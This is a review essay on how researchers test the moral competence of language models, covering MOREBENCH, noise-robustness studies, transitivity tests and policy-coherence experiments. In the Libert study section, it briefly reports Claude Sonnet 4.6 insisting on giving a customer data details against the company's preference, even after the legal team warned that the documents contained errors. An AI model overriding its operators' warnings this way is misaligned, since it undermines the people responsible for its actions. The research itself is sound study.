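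Most researchers have tested moral competence by measuring agreement. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 evaluations of language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of online workers or experts. Only 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent, and only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) is a more refined test of agreement. The models tested matched people on dilemmas where most people agree, but did not reproduce the spread of opinion where people disagree. Prompting the models to consider more values narrowed this gap, but matching people more closely does not necessarily make a model's moral judgement better.

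Researchers can also ask people to compare answers without knowing who wrote them. People may recognise a better answer than the one they would have given, so they can rate a machine's answers above human ones. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants could tell a language model's moral evaluations from human ones but rated the model's higher in quality. However, people can rate an answer highly because it is fluent, even if it is wrong.

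### Three obstacles and how to test for them

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026), which Joshua May worked on, describes three obstacles to showing that a model is morally competent and doesn't merely perform well.

Haas and colleagues describe a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without basing its answer on the considerations it mentions. Language models have been trained on the standard dilemmas and a great deal of commentary on them. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions designed to make it hard for a model to succeed by predicting what people want to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want researchers to repeat each question in different words and formats, because some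 models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

Another obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral case, and their importance depends on context. The proposed test varies details in each question, some morally relevant, like the purpose of the lie in May's example, and some irrelevant, like the day it was told.

The last obstacle is pluralism, since norms vary between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest a global initiative to develop separate evaluations for different cultures, as they don't think a clever test can solve the problem. According to Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, the roadmap also calls for widely used models to accommodate several sets of moral commitments at once. This makes inconsistency harder to interpret, because a model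 that answers differently in Japan and Mexico might be unreliable or adapting sensibly. Existing cultural tests are little help. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of one of them, notes that they usually reduce cultural judgement to a single score or label, and cites evidence that small changes to the prompt can matter more than any real difference between cultures.

### Finding what matters in a noisy story

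Kilov and colleagues had already tried in 2025 to test the parts of moral competence separately. They asked six language models and members of the public to identify the morally relevant features of each story, weigh them, say why each one matters, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help. They then had other people compare the answers in pairs, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn those choices into scores.

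The first experiment used twelve published dilemmas and 590 raters. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying relevant features. The best of these was GPT-4o, whose score implies that it would win about 58% of comparisons with a human answer. Kilov and colleagues used the best of four to six human answers to each dilemma but the first answer from each model, so if anything the comparison favoured people.

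Published dilemmas make the morally relevant features easy to identify, because they leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" and "lie" that signal what is at stake. The models may also have seen these dilemmas in training. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote twelve new stories in more neutral language, with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones, and added answers from professional philosophers. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score that implies winning about 41% of comparisons. The other three models did roughly as well as people, and all six were about as good as people at explaining why features mattered and drawing a conclusion.

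The new stories were unfamiliar as well as noisy, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from the noise. The philosophers' answers scored no higher than the public's on any task. Philosophers may be no better at these tasks, but the raters were ordinary people, who may not have recognised what was better about an expert's answer. A machine that reasoned better than the public could also score no higher if raters didn't recognise its better reasoning.

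### Scoring reasoning against experts' criteria

Expert criteria avoid this dependence on lay opinion. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 people with a background in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 criteria per dilemma. A criterion might require the answer to list everyone affected. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and another language model judges whether an answer meets it. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100.

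The criteria leave room for disagreement about the verdict. As a check, two groups of experts wrote good analyses of the same 30 cases but argued for opposite conclusions. Their analyses had almost the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

*MOREBENCH* applied the criteria to the intermediate reasoning of 14 models from the generation of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about logical reasoning, such as explaining how to trade one consideration against another. Scores on logical reasoning ranged from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65% for the largest Qwen3 model. Scores on maths and coding tests did not predict the overall results. In a separate set of 150 cases, the models were better at reasoning as a Kantian or a utilitarian than as a virtue ethicist. This matters to designers who want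 to correct a model using one particular theory.

Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so *MOREBENCH* also has a length-adjusted score, which is the original score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average answer length in characters. A model that scores 60 with answers averaging 2,000 characters drops to 30, while one that scores 40 with answers averaging 1,000 characters stays at 40. Kierans and colleagues object that this adjustment rewards models for meeting the criteria without showing their reasoning. They also point out that a model can mention a consideration without using it to reach its conclusion.

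Zhu and Lazar argue that the criteria made the models look worse than they were. In June 2026 they asked models to write criteria for cases, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 cases, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' lists, weighted by importance. The same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%. An ordinary answer has to develop an argument, and a good one may leave out points its author knows.

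Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human-written criteria broke *MOREBENCH*'s rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. Many were too specific or combined several demands. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

This is good evidence that the original scores understated what the models knew, but weaker evidence that they reason well. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81% of the philosophers' points, so listing relevant considerations may be easy for a language model. Nearly every model passes the test after the rewriting, so it can't identify one that is unusually good. The small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2.

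Zhu and Lazar say that without people's scores on the same analysis task, nobody can tell whether 60% is above or below human level. The experts' analyses of 30 cases scored about 0.54, which suggests that a model scoring 0.7 isn't obviously worse than a competent philosopher. The comparison is rough, since the experts' analyses were only about 500 words long and other differences could matter.

### Listing the same considerations despite distractions

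Human baselines can also be contaminated by language models. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, cite a study in which language models had a part in up to 45% of the answers to a survey. Using one model to mark another doesn't solve the problem, since the marker needs the ability being tested. Kilov and colleagues therefore compared each model's answers to a case with its answers to the same case after they added irrelevant material. A model that can tell what matters should list much the same moral features both times.

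They generated 1,000 short cases and added noise in five ways: a cheerful, neutral or upsetting story before the case, irrelevant details inside it, or an unrelated earlier conversation. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the relevant features of each version. A separate program converted each feature into numbers representing its meaning, found the closest match in the other version's list, and averaged the similarities. A score of 1 means the two lists match perfectly.

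The models' average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86. Answers to unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, so every model scored well above the level that would suggest its answers no longer concerned the case. A much weaker model fell to about that level under several kinds of noise, which shows that the measure can detect failure. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about.

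But the average can stay high even when a model misses the one feature that matters. If seven features match at 0.9 and the best match for an eighth, that the patient never consented, is only 0.5, the average is still 0.85. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same generic list every time. They rely on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that models handle the undistorted cases well.

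### Keeping to one policy

A model can list the same considerations every time and still act differently. In September 2026, Libert and colleagues tested what models do, using four conditions that a coherent policy should meet whatever its moral content:

- *Stability*: rewording a case doesn't change the verdict.
- *Monotonicity*: as the stakes rise, the verdict may change at some point, but it doesn't go back and forth.
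- *Decisiveness*: the model doesn't choose as if by tossing a coin.
- *Pareto viability*: if everyone involved prefers one option and the relevant authorities permit it, the model takes it.

The tests put nine models in three jobs. In one, the model detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In another, it can recommend a more expensive service to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial company asks how it uses personal data, and the model can answer or, as the company prefers, just link to the privacy policy. Each job came in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, with and without a clearly better option. Each model made 10,500 decisions.

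Each condition gets a score of at most 1. The decisiveness score is the average of 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) across the levels of stakes, where *p* is how often the model takes the action. A model that acts half the time scores 0, and one that acts 90% of the time scores 0.64. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four condition scores, so a 0 on any condition makes the overall score 0.

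No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Average overall scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Rewording alone could shift the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. Success in one job didn't carry over to the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the privacy question.

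The two best scores on the privacy question went to models with opposite policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always told the customer, while Kimi K2.6 usually followed the company's preference and sent the link. This is by design, since the test scores models on consistency, whichever policy they follow. But a program that always put poor patients last could do well on the first three conditions, and on the fourth too if nobody involved spoke for the poor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also sometimes too firm, insisting on giving the customer details after the legal team had warned that the company's documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

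Libert and colleagues used only three invented jobs, and each let the model choose only between acting and not acting. They therefore treat their scores as a demonstration of the method, not a ranking of models. Even so, a swing of 99 points is hard to justify when every morally relevant fact is the same.

### Ranking moral wrongs

If a model judges that act A is worse than act B and that B is worse than act C, it should also judge that A is worse than C. Otherwise no set of numbers could represent how wrong the model judges each act to be. Wasson and colleagues used this requirement, called transitivity, to check whether models weigh moral values against one another.

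Researchers asked five models which of two wrongful acts was worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. There were seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which made 21 pairs. The researchers presented the pairs at six levels of severity and in two orders, giving 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. For each choice, they read the probability the model assigned to each answer before it wrote anything.

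In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely answers to all 21 pairs fitted a single ranking. The model followed such a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. People's moral judgements have passed tests of transitivity, so the models may be less consistent than people. Still, 36 is far more than chance would produce, since tossing a coin for each pair would give a consistent ranking in only about one set in 400 (7! / 2²¹).

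The order in which the two acts were presented had a large effect, as it does for people judging trolley cases. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. One of Grok's rankings was almost completely reversed, which suggests that the position of the answers produced some of the apparent ranking.

Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can produce a moral ranking that a model doesn't have. Suppose the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in one set of cases, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 in another. Both sets of preferences are circular. In the first, for example, the model tends to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. But the averages are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.6, which rank A first, B second and C third. When the researchers averaged each model's actual answers, four of the five models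 appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Models tested | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others | Analyse new stories full of irrelevant detail | Three of six worse than the public at finding what matters |
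| *MOREBENCH* | GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families and others | Reason about dilemmas | 48% of criteria for logical reasoning satisfied |
| Zhu and Lazar | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | Write criteria for a good answer | Those three captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points |
| Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others | List relevant features with and without noise | All eight stayed close to their original lists |
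| Libert and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and others | Decide whether to act | None of nine coherent in all three jobs |
| Wasson and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others, without reasoning | Choose the worse of two acts | 36 of 60 sets fitted a ranking, eight of them firmly |

Newer models probably explain some of the difference between the two studies of noisy stories. They can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.4 kept its list of considerations stable in July's test but had the lowest overall score in September's, with a 97-point swing from rewording. The tests also differed in that the model had to say what was relevant in July and act on it in September.

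The results depend just as much on the scoring. The July study counted a model as stable if its lists were clearly more alike than lists for unrelated cases, whereas Libert and colleagues lowered a model's stability score whenever rewording changed its decisions by more than chance would. Zhu and Lazar raised the average score on *MOREBENCH* by 18 points by rewriting the criteria alone. The models in the July study also reasoned at length before answering, while those in the transitivity test couldn't reason at all beforehand. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would have made those models' choices more orderly.

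Together, the results fit the fairly simple explanation that recent models are good at naming what matters in a case but much less reliable at using it to reach a decision. A kidney program has to decide, so its designers should give more weight to the tests of verdicts. They would also have to test the model they plan to use, because there are already newer models than those in the table.

### Which tests could reveal an improvement

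Testing whether a system agrees with people can only show that it is similar to them. Scoring it against expert criteria can show that it reasons better than the public, provided that members of the public do the same task. These criteria work less well for a system that reasons better than the experts, because it gets no credit for good points they missed. Zhu and Lazar found more than twice as many points that appeared only in a model's list as points that appeared only in a philosopher's. But many of the models' extra points were about framing the problem or giving practical advice, and someone still has to judge whether they improve the analysis.

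Tests of stability and consistency can show that a machine is better than people in one respect without anyone knowing the right answers. People's verdicts change with wording and order, so a model with stable verdicts would be an improvement. To establish this, researchers would have to give people and models the same cases, which the July and September studies didn't do. A good result still wouldn't show that the verdicts were right, because a consistently prejudiced model would also pass.

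The hospital could partly solve the scoring problem by deciding in advance which of its 100 pairs the correction should change. On the rest, agreement with the public still counts as success, and a drop in agreement would mean the correction had damaged judgements that were already sound. For the pairs that should change because people lacked information, the hospital could ask people to choose, tell them about dialysis or the prognosis for cancer in remission, and ask again. If the program matches their second answers better than their own first answers do, it has improved on their judgement by a standard they accept.

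There is no such test for a correction that informed people would still reject, such as ignoring a patient's drinking altogether. The hospital can check that the program ignores drinking however a case is worded and whichever patient is listed first, but it would have to defend the correction itself by argument.
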